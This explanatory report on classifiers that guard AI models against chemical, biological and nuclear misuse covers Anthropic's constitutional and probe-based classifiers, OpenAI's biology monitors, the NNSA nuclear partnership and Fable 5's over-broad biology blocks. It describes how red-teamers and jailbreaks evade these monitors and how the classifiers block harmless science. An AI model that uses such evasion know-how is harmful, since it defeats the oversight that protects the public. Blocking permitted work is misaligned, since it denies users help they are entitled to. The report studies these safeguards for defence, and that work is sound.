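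The opposite problem is a long project whose steps all look ordinary. Suppose someone spends three months asking about laboratory equipment, cell culture and how to interpret failed experiments. Most such questions come from graduate students. Any danger lies in the plan that connects them, so a definition applied to one request at a time will miss it. Anthropic warned in August that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research in this way.

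The government deals with this by making scientists responsible for the whole project. Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist must keep assessing the work as it develops, stop at once if it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, and notify the authorities within 24 hours. The review board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project poses no such risk. This is sensible for scientists who might start doing dangerous work by accident, but someone who is hiding a weapons project will lie on the form.

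A developer has no honest lead scientist to rely on, but it can look for signs of misuse in users' conversations. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic with Opus 4, expected a weapon maker to need weeks or months of help. OpenAI therefore concentrated on detecting patterns of prolonged malicious use instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question. This could let the graduate student's questions through, if the system can distinguish a suspicious pattern from ordinary doctoral research.

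Detecting a pattern also takes several requests, and by then the model has answered some of them. A block on virology stops every virological step, including the first, however innocent it looks. That is probably the best reason to accept such a crude boundary against attackers who know how to hide their purpose.

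## How domain classifiers work and how their errors are measured

A domain classifier scores each request or answer for how likely it is to fall in a restricted, hazardous domain, and the developer decides what happens when the score is high. The developer has to apply the restriction to every conversation, and there are far too many for people to read. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get it to answer anyway. The classifier is an additional check on both requests and answers.

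### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic starts by writing the constitution, which sorts content into classes. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example closer to a real dispute, in which Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly.

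Anthropic then turns these rules into training examples by having Claude write many requests and answers for every class, harmless and harmful. This way, the company doesn't have to collect real requests for weapons, which are presumably rare. It translates examples into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise more than plainly worded English. It also adds a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false positives.

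Anthropic then trains language models on the labelled examples until their scores closely match the labels. The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read Claude's answer as it was generated and could stop it before it was complete.

This method lets the developer change the boundary by rewriting the rules, generating new examples and retraining, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in August 2026. But the classifier learns mostly from invented conversations, and real virologists may not write like the ones in Claude's examples. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on Anthropic's second system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) suggest that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

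### Thresholds and responses

The developer sets a threshold, and the system acts when a score exceeds it. For most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the classifier flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. They then measured how many attacks the classifier caught. Fixing the flag rate in advance allows a fair comparison between classifiers. But a rate on WildChat, like Anthropic's average for Fable 5 sessions, covers general use, so it is a poor guide to how often the classifier flags biologists' conversations.

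The simplest response to a high score is to refuse, either by giving no answer or by stopping partway through one. Fallback, which Anthropic uses for Fable, passes the request to a weaker model instead. This makes a false positive less disruptive than a refusal would, but it also makes a correct flag less effective, because the weaker model may still give a malicious user some help.

A developer can also log the conversation without interrupting it. Logging can't prevent a harmful answer, but it lets the developer investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifier. It also lets the developer test a new classifier in a shadow deployment, where the classifier scores real conversations without affecting them and the developer counts how many it would have blocked.

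### Anthropic's first system

Anthropic published its first system in February 2025, after inviting people to attack a prototype, a practice called red-teaming. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that produced detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one. The prototype was impractical, though, because it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power.

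Anthropic revised the system, and the most quoted figures come from its own automated tests of the revised version:

- **Attack success:** Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts. Without classifiers, 86% of them worked on Claude, and with classifiers 4.4% did.
- **Refusals:** In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant.
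- **Computing cost:** Running the guarded model took 23.7% more computing power than running the model alone.

The attack figure came from fixed prompts, so it doesn't measure how well the system resists human attackers, who adapt when a prompt fails. Anthropic tested that in a public demonstration the same month, using eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. For five days, nobody got through all eight questions. Then four participants did, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak.

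Anthropic argued that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real product. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a weapon maker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have updated them after each discovery. Both points are fair, but a determined attacker would have much longer than a week.

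### Judging the whole exchange

"Keep it at 60 degrees and stir for an hour" could be a step in making a sauce or a nerve agent. A classifier can't distinguish the two from the answer alone, and the question alone doesn't show how much the model will reveal. Further testing of the 2025 design showed that attackers could exploit these limits with questions and answers that looked harmless when read separately.

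Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both the request and the answer. It scores the request first, then keeps scoring the request and the growing answer together as the model writes, several tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

They compared the designs by red-teaming, again with eight forbidden questions on CBRN weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against a rebuilt version of the 2025 design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by slightly more than half.

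Context may also have helped harmless users. The rebuilt 2025 design refused 0.073% of real traffic and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%, perhaps because an alarming phrase in an answer often looks innocent when read with the question. However, the exchange classifier used a larger model to read the answers, so it added 50% more computing than the 2025 design did.

### A cheap screen before a costly one

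Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues first screen every exchange with a classifier that needs less compute, then pass suspicious ones to a second stage, which makes the decision. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because a harmless user whose question goes to the second stage usually notices nothing.

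In the first version of this design, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. This version needed less than a fifth of the extra computing that the exchange classifier did, though much of the reduction came from newer models and better engineering. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining extra computing because it processed all traffic, so the researchers looked for a first stage that added almost no computing.

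They found it inside the guarded model. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

In this formula, a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a number between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. For one open model of moderate size, the researchers estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

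Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. A conversation that ends in weapon instructions may open with a greeting, and simple training would train the probe to score greetings as suspicious. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag. They also weighted each position in proportion to e raised to the power of its score, so that training concentrated on the passages the probe already scored highest. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. This weighting also heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

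In the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screens every exchange. If its score is high enough, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On a set of recorded attacks, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of a separate classifier.

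However, the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The second stage can correct some of these errors, but the probe still contributes more than half of the final score. Any remaining errors would mainly affect scientists.

### What the January 2026 figures measure

Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, published results for four systems, from the rebuilt 2025 design to the final one. Anthropic ran the tests.

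| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries | Real traffic refused | Extra computing (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The refusal rate for the final system comes from a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, which is less than 1% of the escalated exchanges. According to Anthropic, the system adds roughly 1% in computing when it guards Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system.

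The 0.05% that Anthropic calls a refusal rate on harmless queries is the share of all queries that the system flagged, because the researchers didn't check which ones were harmless. This makes little difference if nearly all traffic is harmless. The company's claim of an 87% drop in refusals is more misleading, because it compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from the 5,000 conversations in 2025. Compared with the researchers' own rebuilt version of the 2025 design, the drop is about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it. The saving in computing is much better established than the reduction in refusals.

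The robustness figures depend on very small counts. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand queries. Two more discoveries would have raised the rate to 0.015, close to the 0.019 of the 2025 design. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, changing the rewards and giving participants sample questions to practise on. The systems guarded different Claude models too, though the researchers didn't think this mattered much for at least the first comparison.

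No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage system without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. It is therefore encouraging when participants in a reward programme find no universal jailbreak, but a more skilled team might still find one.

An attacker who succeeds may get worse advice than an honest user would. When the researchers tried two attack methods on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

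The researchers also warn that faults in the surrounding software can make even a perfect classifier ineffective. Developers therefore have to test the complete product, not just the classifier.

### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI's system has a similar structure. The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes two tiers that scan all conversations. The first is a fast classifier that identifies the topic. If the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, it goes to a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model classifies the answer against a list of threats and blocks it if it counts as high risk.

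OpenAI's first tier detects a topic, so it should pass an undergraduate's biology homework to the second tier. Anthropic trained its first tier to detect harmful exchanges and jailbreak attempts, so it should usually not pass ordinary homework on. OpenAI's approach depends less on the first tier's ability to recognise harmful intent, but it presumably sends more harmless biology to the second tier, which is more expensive to run. Neither company has published figures that show which approach makes fewer mistakes on the same conversations.

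For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while it runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false positive at the first stage only delays the answer briefly, so OpenAI can set the threshold for pausing low. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each one.

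OpenAI gave the monitor a stricter boundary than the model. In biology and chemistry, the monitor also restricts help that would make dual-use laboratory work easier, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. Accounts that trigger the monitors often enough may get an automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for a trusted access programme, or ban them.

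OpenAI reports that the safety reasoner did about as well in its tests as the one for GPT-5.5. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, using a set of requests called BioTIER. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%, so its false positive rate was nearly five times as high.

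That false-positive rate of 4.7% can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, because SecureBio chose its requests to test biological safeguards, while Anthropic counted flags across all of Claude's traffic. BioTIER also counts an evasive answer as a refusal, even when nothing was blocked.

A later test shows why developers both use classifiers and train models to refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early variant of OpenAI's next flagship model, with the biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would probably have protected the public even if nobody had noticed the fault.

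OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes changing where the company's new models refuse high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. A new model can thus be both more capable and easier to misuse than the last one, so a developer can't assume that old test results still apply.

### Why most flags are false alarms

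Even when a classifier is very accurate, most of the conversations it flags will be harmless if harmful ones are rare enough. In a hypothetical example, suppose 10 out of 10 million conversations with a model are harmful. The classifier detects 95% of harmful conversations and has a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

If 10 out of 10 million conversations are harmful, a classifier that flags 0.05% of harmless conversations would flag about 5,000 of them, along with 9 or 10 of the harmful ones. Only about 1 in 530 flagged conversations would be harmful. Most flags would be wrong despite the low error rate because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by a million to one.

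The base rate, which is the share of cases that are harmful before any screening, matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. If 1,000 of the 10 million conversations were harmful, the same classifier would flag 950 of them and still flag about 5,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in six would be correct. A developer can easily count its flags but can't tell what share are correct without reviewing conversations or estimating the base rate.

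This limits how a developer can reasonably respond to a single flag. Banning everyone the classifier flagged would punish thousands of innocent people to stop about ten harmful conversations. Giving everyone flagged a weaker answer is much easier to justify.

Repeated flags are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, but correlated errors weaken that evidence. The features that trigger a classifier once will probably trigger it again, so a harmless user such as a virologist may be flagged every day. If errors were independent, hardly any harmless user would be flagged several times in a month. Missed cases are correlated too. Someone who needs 20 harmful answers would almost certainly be caught if each had an independent 95% chance of detection. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because it works on many questions, which is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on finding one.

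False positives can be concentrated in one subject. In the same invented example, suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million conversations concern biological research and that all 5,000 false positives fall among them. The false positive rate is still 0.05% overall, but it is 5% for the biological research conversations.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false positives, but the classifier then misses more harmful conversations. The next table continues the invented example with 10 harmful conversations in 10 million.

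| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.005% | 7 | 500 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 5,000 |
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 9.9 | 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches an extra 2.5 harmful conversations on average and flags 4,500 more harmless ones, or 1,800 for each extra catch. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 0.4 more harmful conversations and flags another 45,000 harmless ones, or 112,500 for each extra catch. The last few harmful conversations look most like harmless ones, so catching them requires flagging many more harmless conversations.

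Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. If letting a harmful conversation through is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should choose the middle threshold. If it is a million times as bad, the low threshold is better. A developer worried about a pandemic could defend the million-to-one ratio, provided that it counts only the harm a flag prevents, excluding any help the weaker model would give anyway.

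Retraining can lower both error rates at once, which moving a threshold can't do. When a developer reports fewer false positives, readers therefore also need to know whether the detection rate changed. Both rates need to be measured on the same test, with the same kinds of requests, before and after the change.

OpenAI made a similar change in October 2026, though to the model's own refusals rather than a classifier's threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it uses Astra's weights with no additional training. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. The share of correct answers rose from 63.3% to 78.3%,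 counting each model's most frequent answer in 32 attempts. The additional answers could help an attacker as well as a drug developer, and OpenAI offers this version only to organisations it has approved.

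## Nuclear weapons classifiers built with government partners

Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. It worked with the government because much of what makes a nuclear question dangerous is classified. A retired warhead designer might recognise a revealing question about metallurgy but would not be allowed to tell an AI company what it reveals. By contrast, a company that restricts biology can hire biologists to write its rules and review its classifier's mistakes, because most biological knowledge is public.

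### Classified knowledge as an obstacle

Secrecy affects almost every stage of building a classifier. The company can't write precise rules without knowing which details matter, and it can't measure uplift properly because only someone who knows the secrets can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is right. A precise rule would also be sensitive, since anyone who read an instruction to flag questions about a particular alloy would learn that the alloy matters.

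The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also says in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that developers who lack realistic information about threats struggle to design tests or to decide what level of capability counts as a risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), Lackner and Kara suggest that this may be why AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones.

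Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design can be "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment someone produces it, even if they used no government files. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A language model could also produce such a design by skilfully combining public papers, so keeping secret documents out of the training data isn't enough to make the model safe.

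### From red-teaming to a list of indicators

The NNSA began assessing Claude models in April 2024. Its staff spent a year red-teaming them in a secure environment, then used what they learned to compile a list of risk indicators. These are signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with Anthropic, which turned them into a classifier.

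The two sides then had to test the classifier. The NNSA couldn't release classified information, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations, so they settled on synthetic prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples that the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts.

Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. This let the NNSA correct mistakes without explaining the physics behind them, although a clever engineer might guess some of it from enough corrections on similar prompts.

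When Anthropic announced the project on 21 August 2025, it was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic. It described this as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic's headline figure was 96% accuracy (96.2% before rounding). The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios originally reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* that the remaining 5.2% were harmless conversations the classifier had flagged, but has since corrected the article to say they were harmful ones it had missed.

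These three figures also show roughly how much of the test set was harmful. All the errors were missed harmful prompts. They made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so about 73% of the set must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). Anthropic didn't publish the counts, but the following reconstructed counts would produce its percentages.

| Type of prompt | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
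|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| All | 219 | 93 | 312 |

Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of prompts, so the detection and false-positive rates are more useful. A classifier that flagged every prompt in this set would have been 74% accurate, and one that flagged nothing would be nearly 100% accurate on real traffic, where almost nobody is designing a nuclear weapon.

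The measured false-positive rate of zero is uncertain because it comes from only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of such prompts in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 81. A nuclear engineering department would regularly trigger a classifier with a 3.6% false-positive rate.

Anthropic refined the classifier repeatedly. If it took its final figures from prompts it had already used for those refinements, the figures would overstate how well the classifier handles new prompts. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, and Anthropic didn't specify in its post whether it kept some unseen prompts for the final test.

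The best reason to trust the classifier is that the NNSA checked the labels. A company working alone could have tested thousands of prompts and still misjudged which ones were dangerous. But outsiders can't see the prompts or the indicators, so they have to trust the company and the NNSA, which both want the project to succeed. A national laboratory that had no part in the work could run new prompts through the classifier and publish only the error rates, which would reveal no secrets.

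### What happened on live traffic

Anthropic reported that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than its test prompts. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic recognised the mistake through hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A single conversation about uranium enrichment may look suspicious, but it is easier to explain when many others mention the same news story.

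The classifier therefore produced some false positives on live traffic, though Anthropic didn't give a rate. Anthropic still considered the classifier a success, partly because it had caught some of the company's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than one they could have prepared for, but their prompts were probably as blatant as the synthetic ones, and Anthropic gave no example of the classifier catching a real person who wanted a weapon.

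How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. Salem (2025) reported in *NNSA teams up with AI company* that Anthropic was working on a way to block concerning conversations, including those that could help someone build a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. In its own account of the first deployment, Anthropic mentions only monitoring. A silent flag does not affect a student if a reviewer dismisses it. It also reveals less than a block, because someone who can see which questions get blocked can vary the wording and learn which details the government worries about.

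### Material, facilities and terrorists

A classifier for nuclear knowledge is of limited use if lack of knowledge isn't what stops people from building a bomb. Lackner and Kara think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group. They think such a group might manage a crude device from public information, so the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. A few kilograms of plutonium, or a somewhat larger amount of highly enriched uranium, could be enough, but governments keep these materials behind armed guards and fortified barriers.

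Their report came out of workshops with nuclear security experts and AI developers, which the Frontier Model Forum funded. The experts were most worried that a model could help someone choose and attack a facility. Public regulatory applications, environmental reviews and court records contain a lot of detail about nuclear sites, but few attackers could read it all. A model could combine these documents, look for weaknesses and perhaps fill in redacted passages. Some experts pointed out that older software can also search large amounts of data, so they weren't sure how much the newest models add.

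The Forum concluded that it might be better to focus on testing and strengthening the security of facilities than on what AI models can do. This is a serious objection to the classifier, at least where terrorists are concerned. The NNSA's indicators separate weapons development from harmless subjects such as nuclear energy. Someone planning a theft might never ask about weapon design, and a question about a power station's environmental review looks like a question about nuclear energy.

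### What a model adds to a state's programme

A state that can make its own plutonium or enriched uranium doesn't need to steal any, so expertise may matter more to it. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and hide the work. They note that producing the material usually requires large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, while the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. If they are right, a model would help most with the stage that inspectors are least able to see, which is probably the best argument for a classifier that concentrates on weapon design.

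Allison and Herzog also built a mathematical model of the race between concealment and detection. They give a score P to the technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme, such as AI and 3D printing, and a score D to those that help others find it. The difference is their Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The model starts with P at 20 and D at 50, because detection currently has the advantage. It assumes that ten states could start a secret programme and that each has a 0.5% chance of doing so in any year. If P doubles every three years, the model gives a 16% chance of undetected proliferation within ten years. If P doubles every seven months, the chance is 33%.

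Heavy early investment in detection cuts the first figure almost to zero but the second only to 32%. Allison and Herzog infer that if AI advances very quickly, controlling the technology itself or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb would achieve more than better detection. They present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. The speeds are assumptions, so the result can't show whether a chatbot has ever helped a weapons programme.

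Allison and Herzog also discuss an opposing view from Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programmes. Complex equipment, weak institutions and a lack of practical skill have slowed such programmes in the past. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states already have people who can use it, and they compare these people to the drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of Ukraine's military drone operations. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a racing pilot already has most of the skills needed to fly a military drone, whereas someone who is good with chatbots would still have to learn practical skills such as machining plutonium.

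A state can also avoid the classifier completely by running a model with published weights on its own computers. Some adversaries use Claude anyway. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) covers a report that Anthropic published in September on how malign actors use commercial AI services despite the safeguards. The report is some evidence that people working on a state's weapons will use an American chatbot, but missile work is not nuclear weapons work, and using a model doesn't prove that it helped much.

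### Nuclear secrets in company hands

Some critics worry less about the classifier's accuracy than about AI companies getting closer to nuclear secrets. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue that these companies lack the expertise to judge which information is secret or to manage its misuse. They warn that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data would absorb some of it, which attackers could then extract. They were writing mainly about using AI to prepare licensing documents for nuclear plants, but they also criticised OpenAI's partnership with the US national laboratories on nuclear weapons security.

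Anthropic's arrangement avoids much of this danger, because the NNSA chose what to share and did the secret part of the testing itself. Anthropic also agrees with part of the criticism, saying that these risks are hard for a private company to evaluate alone. The objection applies more strongly to a laboratory that gives a model classified documents to work on. According to Axios, Anthropic and the NNSA had also been looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.

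The NNSA was therefore a potential customer as well as a tester. Six days after announcing the classifier, Anthropic (2025) introduced an advisory council that included former senators and former defence, intelligence and energy officials. The council's tasks included finding uses for AI in national security and deepening the company's partnerships with government. The classifier gave Anthropic a good example of such a partnership to show people like these. The NNSA gained some protection on a private service whose conversations it can't read, and a year's close experience of what the models could do.

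These motives don't make the classifier any less accurate, but they are a good reason to want someone else to test it.

### Sharing the method

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. In its January 2026 update, the Forum links to Anthropic's work as an example of a possible safeguard but doesn't report that any other developer has adopted it. The Forum also describes "substantial uncertainty" in the nuclear field about which further measures are necessary and which industry should take them.

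Outsiders may not learn much more about how other companies use the method. The Frontier Model Forum says on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that it will release material on this subject only after expert review, because publications could help people create nuclear threats. This is reasonable, but it makes the safeguards harder to compare. The Forum also wants to design tests of nuclear security risks that don't depend on classified information, so more researchers could run them.

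Anthropic believes that governments and companies could copy the partnership in other areas of national security. The partnership is less necessary in biology and chemistry because so much of the relevant science is public. For example, SecureBio, a private organisation, could test OpenAI's biology safeguards. A government could still contribute knowledge from secret weapons programmes or intelligence about current ones, and the same exchange of indicators and synthetic prompts would let it do so without revealing its sources.

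Developers have also been recruiting their own weapons specialists. Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală”*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's coverage, describes an Anthropic vacancy for someone with at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives and some knowledge of dirty bombs. OpenAI advertised a similar post covering biological and chemical risks. In July 2026, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was hiring analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm. These specialists can improve a company's judgement considerably, but those who once worked on nuclear weapons still can't pass on classified knowledge.

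### The dispute with the US government

The partnership depended on good relations between Anthropic and the US government, and those relations broke down in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, President Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's AI immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

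The order also affected the nuclear laboratories. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and employs nearly 10,000 people. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and its uses of Anthropic's technology, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. R&D World's *Can your lab still use Claude?* found that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether they could keep using the model, even for routine work.

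On 27 August, a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic over the broader restrictions on federal use, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Separately, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Anthropic responded by suspending both models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

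None of this would necessarily shut off the nuclear classifier, because Anthropic runs it on its own systems and already has the indicators. But if the NNSA stopped cooperating, the company would lose the only partner known to have checked its labels against classified knowledge. It could retrain the classifier for a new model, but it would have no reliable way to tell whether that model had learned something dangerous that the 2025 indicators didn't cover.

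## Over-inclusiveness: harmless requests that are blocked

A classifier can block a harmless request by mistake, or because the developer deliberately designed it to block a broad range of requests. When users complained about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifier was mostly working as Anthropic intended.

### A wide boundary in exchange for an earlier release

At launch on 9 June, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after launch. Fable 5 answered the same question normally soon afterwards, so either Anthropic had already adjusted something or the classifier was inconsistent. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, the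 anonymous biologist complained that the restriction also caught questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

The rule covered almost all of biology, so the classifier could have blocked all these requests without making an error. Anthropic expected the blocks to frustrate people but accepted them so that everyone else could have the model sooner.

Everyone else gained less time than Anthropic had planned because of the US export controls of 12 June. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The public therefore had Fable 5 with its original boundary for only about 39 days of the two months between the launch and 6 August, when Anthropic narrowed the restriction. Programmers still benefited from those days of access.

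The launch post also promoted the model's ability to do the kind of work that its safeguards blocked. Anthropic reported that its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards, and that 9 of 14 protein targets had yielded strong drug candidates. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported these claims alongside a reaction from Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, who wrote, "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." He was also mocking a separate limit on AI development. Anthropic argues that a model capable of designing drugs is capable enough to cause concern. This is true, but it means that users lose the most from the restriction in the cases where the model is most useful.

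### The August retuning

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Patients and students should now mostly get answers from Fable 5, and health professionals should get more help with clinical tasks. The change reached Anthropic's own apps and developer platform first, and customers using Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft later.

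*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users saw harmless requests trigger the safeguards while Anthropic was tuning them, and that some sessions stopped mid-task. After the update, one observer joked that the model still refused to explain basic human reproduction.

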